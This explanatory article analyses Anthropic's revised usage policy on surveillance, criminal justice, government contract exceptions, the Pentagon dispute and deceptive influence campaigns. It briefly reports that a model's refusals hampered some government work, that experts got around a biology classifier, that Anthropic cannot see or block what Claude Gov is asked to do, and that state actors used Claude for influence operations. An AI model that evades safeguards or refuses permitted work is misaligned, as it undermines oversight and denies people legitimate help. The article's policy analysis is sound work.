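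The classifier did little to stop the toxin researchers. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts studying new compounds. Anthropic has therefore reached a stronger conclusion about biology. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to check who the users are first, because a classifier can't determine an expert's intentions from a technical question. Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, similarly told The New York Times that access at this level should be limited to trusted researchers (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026).

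Checking users would help with people who use false names. It would help less with a state laboratory that has respectable staff, some of whom may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

The revised policy names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for drone makers, quarries or defence suppliers to apply to if a classifier blocks their legitimate work. In *Anthropic's prospectus*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that the company's investor prospectus reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, and that these have troubling implications for modern warfare.

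## Surveillance and criminal justice

Anthropic's earliest policy, in 2023, banned businesses from using Claude for covert tracking of people, trustworthiness scoring, and parole or sentencing decisions. The June 2024 policy applied these bans to all users, in a section that also covered emotion recognition, biometric categorization and government censorship.

The heading of that section has changed twice. In June 2024 it banned "Criminal Justice, Law Enforcement, Censorship or Surveillance Purposes" without qualification. By September 2025, in the version Gizmodo quotes, it banned only "Prohibited" law enforcement purposes, and the October 2026 revision also applies that word to criminal justice. The entries under the heading are only examples, so the heading sets the ban's maximum scope. That scope has narrowed, although the entries have become longer and more specific.

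| Subject | Earlier wording | October 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking without consent | Location, emotional state or communication (September 2025) | Location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations; property as well as people |
| Stored data | No mention (June 2024) | Counts as tracking if someone analyses it for that purpose |
| Surveillance tools | No general entry (June 2024) | No building or improving tools designed for banned surveillance |
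| Unmasking anonymous people | No separate entry (June 2024) | Banned when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm |
| Social scoring | Banned outright (June 2024) | Banned without notification or consent |
| Emotion recognition | Banned outright (June 2024) | Banned except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categories | Banned for inferring race, politics, religion and similar traits (June 2024) | Same |
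| Government censorship | No analysing or identifying content to censor (September 2025) | Same |
| Criminal justice | No making "determinations" (September 2025) | No making or suggesting decisions, from investigation to release |
| Other police work | Banned, with listed exceptions (June 2024) | Banned if it violates or impairs liberty or rights |

### Tracking people

Most additions to the tracking clause are unlikely to surprise anyone. A private investigator who follows a car also follows its driver, so adding "property" changes little. Anthropic's help article on agents had already listed online activities.

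"Associations" is a more doubtful case. Suppose a consultant uses Claude to work out, from membership lists and photographs, which teachers in a town belong to the same political group. In 2025 the consultant could have argued that this didn't reveal anyone's location or involve reading anyone's messages. But Anthropic's help article barred agents from building profiles around protected attributes or sensitive characteristics, which probably included membership in a political group but not in a chess club.

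The extension to "analysis of previously collected data" matters more in practice. The Policing Project's *How Policing Agencies Use AI* describes software that can search a neighbourhood's stored video for every time a camera recorded a particular person. Licence plate readers store details of passing vehicles with the place and time. Police can therefore reconstruct a person's movements months later without having followed them at the time.

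Governments already hold a great deal of such data. In March 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked a federal appeals court for permission to file a brief supporting preliminary relief for Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. The groups wanted to describe how much data the department and other agencies collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Six months earlier, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) had made a similar argument, writing that AI makes sweeping surveillance both possible and attractive to the people who run it. A ban on live tracking alone would do little to stop an agency from using Claude to read ten years of stored messages, a task that used to require thousands of people.

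By the wording test, the extension mostly clarifies the old clause. People normally say that the police "tracked" a suspect's movements over the past month, and the old clause had no time limit. The 2023 text also covered gathering information on someone in order to track them. The change matters mainly to firms that relied on the argument that searching an archive isn't tracking.

Cornelißen reads the new wording as covering anyone who goes through logs or chat histories to follow individuals. The clause still covers only those who "target or track a person". A shop that has Claude read 10,000 customer chats to find the most common complaint is not tracking any of the customers.

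The clause has no exception for court orders. If a judge authorises the police to collect a suspect's phone records, the collection is lawful, but the suspect still hasn't consented. The revision makes this explicit by naming "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example of banned tracking. In September 2025, OpenAI's rule instead restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which, as Gizmodo noted, may allow monitoring that the law permits.

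The 2023 and June 2024 texts already named facial recognition, predictive policing (forecasting where crimes will happen or who will commit them) and battlefield management (directing forces with information about where people and equipment are) as examples. The September 2025 version almost certainly banned all three, since Anthropic described its 2025 rewrite of these rules as changing only their wording.

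Anthropic has described this part of the policy in court more narrowly than it is written. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the policy has always conveyed the company's view that Claude should not be used for "surveillance of Americans en masse". None of the tracking clauses mentions Americans or mass surveillance. The present clause prohibits tracking even one person, of any nationality, although some agencies may have contracts with different terms.

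### Building the tools

Under the old text, a contractor building a database of licence plate records could have argued that only the police department was doing the tracking. The new entry on surveillance tools rules out that argument, but only for tools designed for banned surveillance.

The policy already prohibited building some tools. The June 2024 text banned building emotion recognition systems, and the section on computer systems bans tools that intercept communications without the system owner's authorisation. Using Claude to build software that secretly copies messages from a spouse's phone was therefore already prohibited. The new entry matters more when the customer owns the equipment, as when a city wants its own cameras to follow one face from street to street.

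Ordinary security cameras probably don't fall under the entry, since the company that makes them doesn't design them for banned tracking. If the same company asks Claude to add a feature that recognises particular passers-by and records when they return, that feature falls under the entry. The policy allows tracking that people have agreed to, so an apartment building could use facial recognition at the front door if all its residents have agreed. Their visitors haven't agreed, so the system would need to ignore them or ask for their consent.

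A user's purpose is hard to detect from a programming request. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), an exploratory case study of OpenAI's chatbot, warns that people can present surveillance work as neutral infrastructure design, coding or data analysis. Classifiers trained on openly harmful language may miss such requests. A hospital merging duplicate patient records and a security service matching dissidents across two databases could send Claude nearly the same request.

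The study also points out a possible gap in the EU AI Act, which prohibits social scoring and real-time biometric identification in deployed systems but may not cover the knowledge that makes such systems cheaper to build. Anthropic's new entry does cover building them, but its effect depends on whether the company recognises these projects, which outsiders have no good way to check. The study recommends regular independent audits of AI providers, with enough access and large enough samples to be useful. It also asks providers to disclose model versions so that others can repeat the tests, and suggests that governments require providers to assess whether their models give practical guidance for building prohibited systems.

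The enforcement test helps little here. Anthropic was acting against some surveillance before it changed the wording, but a camera company can't tell from that whether its own work was already prohibited.

In a related change, the revision adds an entry to the policy's privacy section on combining personal data from several sources into profiles that others can buy, license or see. The old section, in ConductAtlas' copy, had entries on breaking privacy law, misusing private information and passing off a machine as a human. The revision moves the last of these elsewhere.

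This entry prohibits profiling people without their knowledge and consent only when the profile furthers another use that the policy prohibits. It is therefore much narrower than a ban on data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information. A broker could still sell lists of likely caravan buyers, for example. Selling the home addresses of abortion doctors to people who want to threaten them would break the rule, but harassment was already prohibited, so the entry rules out almost nothing that was otherwise allowed.

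### Unmasking, scoring and sorting people

A separate entry in the revision covers identifying or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, and compiling dossiers about them, but only if the user wants to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target. An abuse victim who asks Claude which former partner probably sent a string of threatening messages has none of these aims, but a man trying to find the account of a woman who has blocked him may well have one.

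The word "surveil" makes this entry's scope uncertain. An insurer that links an anonymous post about back pain to a claimant may not intend to harass anyone, but it is arguably surveilling the claimant. Without that word, the entry would mostly repeat the rules on harassment and privacy.

The social scoring rule has loosened since June 2024, when Anthropic banned all scores based on trustworthiness or social behaviour. The ban now applies to scoring people "without notification or their consent", which in ordinary English means that either notification or consent is enough to allow it. A letting website could tell applicants that Claude rates their trustworthiness from their social media posts, and this rule would not prohibit it. The website would still have to comply with the rules on high-risk housing decisions if the score influenced who got a flat, and the rules on tracking if it monitored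 the applicants' accounts.

The ban on emotion recognition also now has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The wording resembles the EU AI Act, which bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, with the same two exceptions. Anthropic's ban is wider because it also applies outside workplaces and schools. A shop would therefore need callers' agreement, or one of the exceptions, to have Claude estimate from recordings how angry each caller was. The tracking clause no longer mentions a person's "emotional state", but this probably makes little difference while the separate ban on emotion recognition remains.

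The entry on biometric categories has barely changed since 2024, and its list of traits closely matches the one in the European law. The entry prohibits using Claude in a system that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data. It does not cover sorting photographs by whether someone wears glasses. It also does not cover inferring someone's politics from their essays, because an essay is not biometric data, although doing this secretly for named people could break the tracking rule.

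The censorship entry prohibits analysing or identifying "specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". A contractor who uses Claude to list posts that a ministry wants deleted clearly violates it. Anthropic separately permits content moderation, so a forum can use Claude to remove insults under its own rules. The policy doesn't define "censor", so it is unclear how the entry applies when a government orders websites to remove illegal material, as many do. A site that uses Claude to find that material is partly acting for the state. Anthropic is unlikely to object to the removal of child abuse images, but the text doesn't distinguish an order to remove them from an order to remove criticism of a president.

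### Decisions in criminal cases

The September 2025 version prohibited "determinations on criminal justice applications". The new entry also covers suggestions, starting with whether to investigate someone.

This widens the prohibition for at least some customers. For example, a prosecutor's office might have Claude read new files and recommend which ones to charge, with a prosecutor making every decision. On 11 November, the office could argue that Claude determined nothing, and could cite Anthropic's August 2025 statement that it supported "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases". From 12 November, the word "suggest" rules out both arguments, and Anthropic makes no allowance for human review.

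The new text covers nearly all the well-known uses of AI in criminal justice. A presidential order directed the US Department of Justice to report on AI's use in sentencing, parole, probation, bail, risk assessment, police surveillance and crime forecasting, among other areas. Anthropic's entry on decisions covers most of these, and the tracking clause covers much of the rest.

Under Anthropic's policy, a tool's function matters more than the stage at which police or courts use it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026), a guide for officials such as police chiefs, judges and public defenders, sorts tools by both the stage at which they are used and the role they play. The policy does not allow a system that ranks burglary reports by which ones deserve a detective, even though nobody is a suspect yet. It presumably allows software that books courtrooms for sentencing hearings,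 which are a late and serious stage of the process.

Civil and immigration rulings are high-risk uses, which Anthropic allows with human review and disclosure. The same public office may therefore have to follow both sets of rules. A tax authority could have Claude recommend a civil penalty, but not whether to prosecute the taxpayer. An immigration official could use Claude's recommendation on an asylum claim, but probably not on whether to detain the applicant. Anthropic doesn't explain the distinction in the policy, and severity can't be the whole reason, because deportation may be far worse for someone than a short prison sentence.

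The rule for other police work is looser than it was in 2024, when Anthropic banned every official law enforcement application apart from two groups of exceptions. One group covered back-office work, including staff training, call-centre support, document summaries and accounting, and the other covered analysing data to find missing people. The current policy bans only law enforcement applications that violate or impair liberty, civil liberties or human rights. For example, a police force that wants Claude to design a road safety leaflet no longer needs an exception, whereas in 2024 it would have needed one and none obviously applied.

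The October 2026 revision omits the exception for finding missing people, which expressly included victims of trafficking. A detective who searches phone records to find a kidnapped child is tracking a person who cannot consent, in a law enforcement investigation, using previously collected data. Read literally, the new text prohibits this on each of these three grounds. Anthropic probably doesn't want that result, since it said in August 2025 that the uses it already permitted would remain permitted, and it could fix the problem with one sentence.

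### What remains permitted

The section ends with a list of things it does not prohibit:

- analysis or tracking that people have agreed to, with fraud detection and anti-money-laundering checks on a financial account as examples
- consumer apps where the user has opted in
- aggregated or anonymised analysis
- content moderation
- authorised security research
- legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts
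- journalism

The June 2024 section had no such list apart from its police exceptions. The list is therefore at least a useful reassurance for journalists and moderators, and it may also loosen the rules for them.

Its first sentence, on agreed analysis and opt-in apps, has no further condition, but its second, which covers everything from aggregated analysis onwards, applies only if the activities "are not used for the purposes prohibited above". If "purposes" meant every act on the list above it, the second sentence would permit journalism only when it involved none of those acts, and such journalism would not need an exception. Anthropic more likely means that nobody can use journalism or research as a cover for spying on people.

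A bank's customers agree to fraud monitoring when they open an account, usually in terms they haven't read, and Anthropic treats this as enough. But someone who sends a customer a suspicious transfer from another bank has made no agreement with the customer's bank. The exemption probably covers the check because it is on the customer's account, but the exemption would be a poor basis for building a file on the sender.

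#### An employer reading staff messages

Suppose a company suspects an engineer of leaking designs and asks Claude to go through the engineer's messages. This targets a person by monitoring their communications, so it requires the engineer's consent. The September 2025 version also required consent for tracking communications, and the revision mainly clarifies that the requirement covers old messages.

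The company may have a legal right to search its own systems, and Cornelißen treats a legal basis as an alternative to consent. Anthropic's text is stricter because it mentions only consent. The employment contract may provide that consent, although an employee who would lose the job by refusing has not agreed very freely.

Other searches of the same messages are less of a problem. If the company asks Claude to find every email about a disputed contract, it is looking for documents, not tracking the people who wrote them. Cornelißen sees no problem with aggregated analysis that contains no personal data, so a monthly summary of what 2,000 employees complain about should be allowed. With the same summary for a team of three, the manager could work out almost exactly who had complained.

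#### A reporter tracing an official's flights

A reporter has a year of public flight records and wants Claude to work out when a minister used a government plane for holidays. Without the exemption for journalism, this would break the tracking rule, because the reporter is using previously collected data to follow someone's movements without consent. The exemption should permit it, since the purpose is to report on public spending and the flights are already over.

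Live tracking is riskier because an app that alerts thousands of readers whenever the minister lands could help people harass or attack the minister, even if its owner calls it journalism. The policy doesn't define journalism, so a blogger with no employer, or a stalker who starts a blog, can make the same argument as a newspaper reporter. Anthropic would have to look at what the person publishes and why.

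#### A detective summarising a case file

Whether the policy allows the detective's use depends on the request. A summary of 40 witness statements for a new colleague is close to the document summaries that Anthropic allowed in 2024, and nothing in the new text clearly prohibits it. The exemption for "legal research and analysis" may also cover it, though a case file is mostly facts and the phrase better fits legal questions, such as what counts as burglary.

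If the file contains phone records and the detective asks for a timeline of the suspect's movements, Claude would be helping to track a person in an investigation, which the policy explicitly bans. If the detective asks who to interview next, Claude would probably be suggesting an investigative decision. Even if the detective asks only for a summary, Claude would more or less be telling the detective what to do if it opened with the three strongest pieces of evidence against a particular man. A careful police force would therefore ask for neutral summaries and have someone check them against the file.

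### Are "suggest" and "consent" too broad?

American officials complained about the old wording before it was revised. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported in September 2025 that the restrictions had caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One official objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their work. Gizmodo argued that the issue is as much legal as moral, since agencies have carried out surveillance without warrants and a company may want to protect itself.

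*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of AI providers' terms from January, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had extensive restrictions on surveillance and criminal justice, while Google had one clause on tracking or monitoring people without consent. Semafor considered Anthropic's policy broad, with fewer exceptions than competitors' policies. The revision has since widened the clause on decisions.

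"Suggest" is the more troublesome of the two words, because almost any useful analysis of a criminal case suggests something, and people other than police might want one. A defence lawyer's submission before sentencing normally asks the judge for a particular sentence, so a lawyer who has Claude draft one is, read literally, using it to suggest a sentencing decision. The exemption for legal research mentions law enforcement agencies and courts but not defence lawyers, while the high-risk rules allow legal advice after review. Anthropic presumably means to restrict officials and the systems that advise them, since it would be strange to give police a clearer right to use Claude for research than the people they arrest.

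The best reply is that a ban on decisions alone would be easy to avoid. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, many police forces have policies that treat a facial recognition match only as a lead for investigators. Even so, EPIC's *APA Comments* reports multiple documented wrongful arrests based solely on facial recognition. If Anthropic banned only final decisions, a police department could call every output a lead, and an officer in a hurry could still treat it as conclusive.

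This evidence supports some restriction on suggestions, but not necessarily one this wide. A list of known wrongful arrests can't show how often officers rely on a match without checking it, and facial recognition makes different mistakes from a language model. EPIC itself asked the government to prohibit arrests based solely on untested technology, which would still let the police use such tools alongside other evidence. EPIC also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that two prominent systems in Chicago and Los Angeles were shut down because of limited effectiveness and significant bias. Those shutdowns are a reason for caution about new systems, but they are weak evidence of how well Claude would rank burglary reports.

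A ban that covers suggestions is reasonable for charging, arrest, sentencing and release, where a wrong suggestion can wrongly deprive someone of their freedom. It is harder to defend for every minor step in an investigation, such as choosing which of six shops to ask first for camera footage. Anthropic could exempt such steps and the work of defence lawyers and still keep most of the protection.

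The policy doesn't define what counts as consent. Tracking someone requires consent, "notification" is enough for social scoring, and selling a profile requires "awareness and agreement." It is unclear whether a notice on an office wall would meet any of these standards. When parents track a seven-year-old's phone, or a family tracks a father with dementia, the only obvious people to give consent are the ones doing the tracking.

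A rule based on lawfulness would avoid these problems, since surveillance law usually covers warrants, children and employees. But it would let each government decide what its police could do with Claude. In a country where the law allows the police to follow any critic of the president, a ban on "unauthorized" monitoring would not protect those critics, while a requirement for consent would. SiliconANGLE defends Anthropic out of a similar concern, arguing that the police should need grounds before they investigate someone and that mass profiling treats everyone as a suspect.

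That argument works well against searching a whole population's messages, but less well against tracking one suspect under a warrant, which police must justify to a judge. Anthropic bans both. For employers and families, a short definition of consent would remove much of the uncertainty without giving any government more power.

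## The exception for government customers

A police force or an army that finds these rules too strict can ask Anthropic for different ones. The policy allows contracts with some government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and any applicable safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

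An agency's mission is what it exists to do, and its legal authorities are the powers the law gives it. A foreign intelligence service could ask to have Claude read intercepted messages, but a parks department would have neither the mission nor the powers to do so. The clause doesn't give any agency a right to an exception. It covers governments other than the American one, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the exceptions it grants.

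The clause has the same wording as in June 2024, but more customers may now need an exception because the rules around it have expanded. One example is a prosecutor's office that has Claude recommend which cases to charge.

### What the clause could relax

Taken literally, the clause would let Anthropic relax any prohibition in the policy, since it doesn't list any that must stay in every contract. The prohibitions Anthropic could realistically relax cover acts that the law allows a state but not a private person, such as designing weapons, directing forces in battle, tracking people without their consent, and breaking into computer systems without their owners' permission. The policy also bans interfering with the operation of military bases, which armies routinely try to do to each other. An exception for child abuse images would serve no public mission, so the clause's conditions should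 rule it out.

The clause is less clear about duties, such as having a qualified person review a decision about public benefits. A duty to review isn't obviously a "use restriction", though a benefits agency that wanted faster decisions could argue that it is.

### What is public about the contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million. A month later the company announced another agreement, to supply all three branches of the federal government.

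Agencies and companies publish few details of such contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain, which cover all four companies. Much of what is known about Anthropic's terms comes from its own lawsuits, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

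According to that order, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the public one.

| Use | Public policy, October 2026 | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
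| Analysing foreign intelligence | Banned if it tracks people without consent | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | Banned if it tracks people without consent | Partly allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Banned without the system owner's authorisation | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned, like tracking a single person | Banned |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Banned, like other weapons work | Banned |

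The California court found that Anthropic can't enforce the two remaining bans technologically and can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. The clause requires "applicable safeguards" to be adequate. For the Pentagon, these seem to consist mainly of the model's training and its promise to comply.

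A contract can also allow uses that the model refuses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, were discussing how to put Claude on the department's internal platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

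Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to act alone where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

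The talks were polite in private and became much less so in public. The main dates in 2026, as the California court gives them, are:

- 9 January: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon contract for AI services must include an "any lawful use" term.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refuses, Hegseth will label it a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
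- 26 February: Amodei publicly refuses.
- 27 February: President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company.
- 3 March: Hegseth signs the formal designation, which reaches Anthropic the next day.
- 5 March: the department's chief information officer orders its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

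The two threats of 24 February are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to have in military systems and the other that the military can't do without it.

Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the risk that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned one use of Claude during active operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports linking this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

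### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts on 9 March. The first, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the term more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions made under it.

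The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

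On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2010 law, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The judge was struck by an email about the contract talks in which Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here," on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

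The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its functions. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes.

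The rulings conflict less than they appeared to in headlines. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. Both courts also seem to accept that Anthropic can't access a deployed model and switch it off, but the D.C. Circuit majority worried about the next version, because Anthropic trains each one and the Pentagon can't keep an old model forever. The California court pointed out that the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new model before approving it, and that Michael's memorandum didn't include an explanation of why this testing wouldn't be enough.

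The two courts do disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The order of events partly supports this, since Hegseth threatened the label two days before Amodei publicly refused, but newspapers were already reporting the dispute by then. The government also told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the concern, accepting the term would not have removed it. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which makes the California court's explanation more convincing for the measures of 27 February.

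### The present position

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but the California court has set aside the one under the 2010 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). In the petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

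In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, an article published on the legal site Lawfare on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they are recent and from the same court.

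Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model.

Anthropic published the revised policy 13 days after losing in Washington and did not change the government clause. It therefore kept the power to decide for itself whether a government's terms are safe enough, a power the Pentagon had objected to.

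### Did the refusal stop anything?

For ordinary military work, the refusal mostly moved business to competitors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners also switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

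It is much harder to tell whether the two forbidden uses also moved to a rival. The Pentagon demanded the right to every lawful use, but that doesn't prove it planned these two. A rival would also have to supply a model capable of them, under terms that allowed them.

The rivals' public policies may be a poor guide to what their military customers can do. In the January comparison of providers' terms, Google's public policy left more room for surveillance than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's Pentagon terms allowed offensive hacking, which its public policy prohibits.

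Hegseth's order of 9 January is better evidence because it applies to every supplier. Unless the department made exceptions, OpenAI, Google and xAI must accept "any lawful use" in any new Pentagon contract for AI services. Hegseth also told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI may have obtained something in return. It and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. His remark is weak evidence of what the layer does, because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Still, the layer adds little to the law unless it can block lawful uses, in which case the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit similar to the ones it had punished Anthropic for.

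The refusal did cause a delay: the Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude on classified systems, even with three large suppliers already under contract. That delay could matter if Congress used the time to write rules on military AI. Otherwise, one company's refusal probably can't prevent a use for long when several others sell similar models. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted in a personal capacity and don't set their employers' terms.

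### Who should set the limits?

#### Elected governments

Hegseth says the military must be free to use what it buys for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. Even when he publicly refused, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

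Michael says that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, the arrangement is also impractical, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

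At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion in Washington, raised the broader question of whether a company should decide what a commercial product can do. According to Courthouse News, he called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but mentioned its rules on election denial and misinformation. A company allowed to refuse help with autonomous killing could also refuse things that most voters want.

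The weakness of this position is that it relies on the word "lawful". The government is usually the first to interpret the laws that apply to it, and much of that interpretation is secret. Where the law doesn't address a new technology, "all lawful uses" includes any use that hasn't yet been prohibited.

#### The supplier

Amodei's case for a right to refuse is strongest when it rests on reliability. A truck maker doesn't tell an army where to drive, but it states the truck's maximum load, and selling the truck as able to carry more would be irresponsible. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a similar limit, since Anthropic knows better than its customers how Claude fails. This argument also implies that the ban should end if the model becomes reliable enough.

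The ban on mass surveillance is closer to a supplier telling the army how to use its product. Anthropic has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have, so its refusal depends on the ordinary freedom not to take part in something one thinks is wrong. Most people would allow a print shop to turn down a job on those grounds. That freedom is harder to defend when there is only one supplier, but the Pentagon had three other suppliers.

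Anthropic also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, and the California court said the department was free to choose one. Since the department could buy elsewhere, it didn't need to punish Anthropic for refusing. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. The supplier's side has the better argument here, because the government's right to decide how it fights justifies ending a contract but not forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic.

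#### The public

Both of these positions leave the decision to people who negotiate in private. The public policy prohibits using Claude for battlefield management or to track a person without consent, but readers cannot tell from it which governments have different terms or which of these rules those terms relax. Undisclosed exceptions make the public rules less believable, even for customers who have no exception.

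The Pentagon terms also protect fewer people than the public rule on tracking, because the term Anthropic defended covers only mass surveillance of Americans. It does not protect a German or a Kenyan whose messages an American agency collects. American law makes a similar distinction, but Anthropic's public policy doesn't.

The best defence of private exceptions is that the alternatives may be worse. Without these exceptions, Anthropic would have to turn down nearly all defence and police work, or loosen its public rules for everyone enough to permit military use. Tailored contracts let it keep strict rules for the general public.

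That is a good reason to have exceptions, but not to hide them. Without revealing any operation, Anthropic could publish which prohibitions it has relaxed, for what kind of agency, and which ones it will never relax. The lawsuits have already made some of this information public for the Pentagon. Outsiders know much less about the terms for other government customers, including any foreign ones.

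## Deceptive campaigns, political and commercial

Some governments have used Claude without negotiating terms, through people who hid who they worked for. Anthropic's threat intelligence report links influence operations to Russian state media, Iranian propaganda institutions and officials of the United Arab Emirates. An influence operation is an attempt to sway people's beliefs or behaviour by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it.

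The new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", covers these operations and their commercial equivalents, such as fake reviews. Its six entries concern whether a campaign misleads people about who is speaking, who is paying or how many others agree. None of them bans persuasion, but a campaign can break the rules even if everything it says is true.

### Where the old rules were

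Most of the scattered rules that Anthropic says it merged into the new section are easy to identify.

| New entry | Closest earlier wording | What the earlier wording left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or impersonated people, accounts, outlets and organisations | Fake personas (disinformation, 2025); artificial political movements (elections, 2025); machines posing as humans (privacy, 2025); fake reviews and comments (fraud, 2024) | Almost nothing |
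| Hidden sponsorship | Political movements that misrepresent their source (elections, 2025) | Sponsors who pay real authors; most commercial messages |
| Networks of seemingly independent outlets | Fake personas; artificial political movements | Real outlets that hide a common source |
| Seeding the sources of search engines and AI systems | Fake personas; spam (fraud, 2024) | Any mention of search engines or AI systems |
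| Building tools for deceptive campaigns | Products that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour (fraud, 2024) | Tools for fake accounts and mass impersonation, by name |
| Selling or raising money for any of this | Promoting the sale of deceptive products (fraud, 2024) | Services, and requests for funding |

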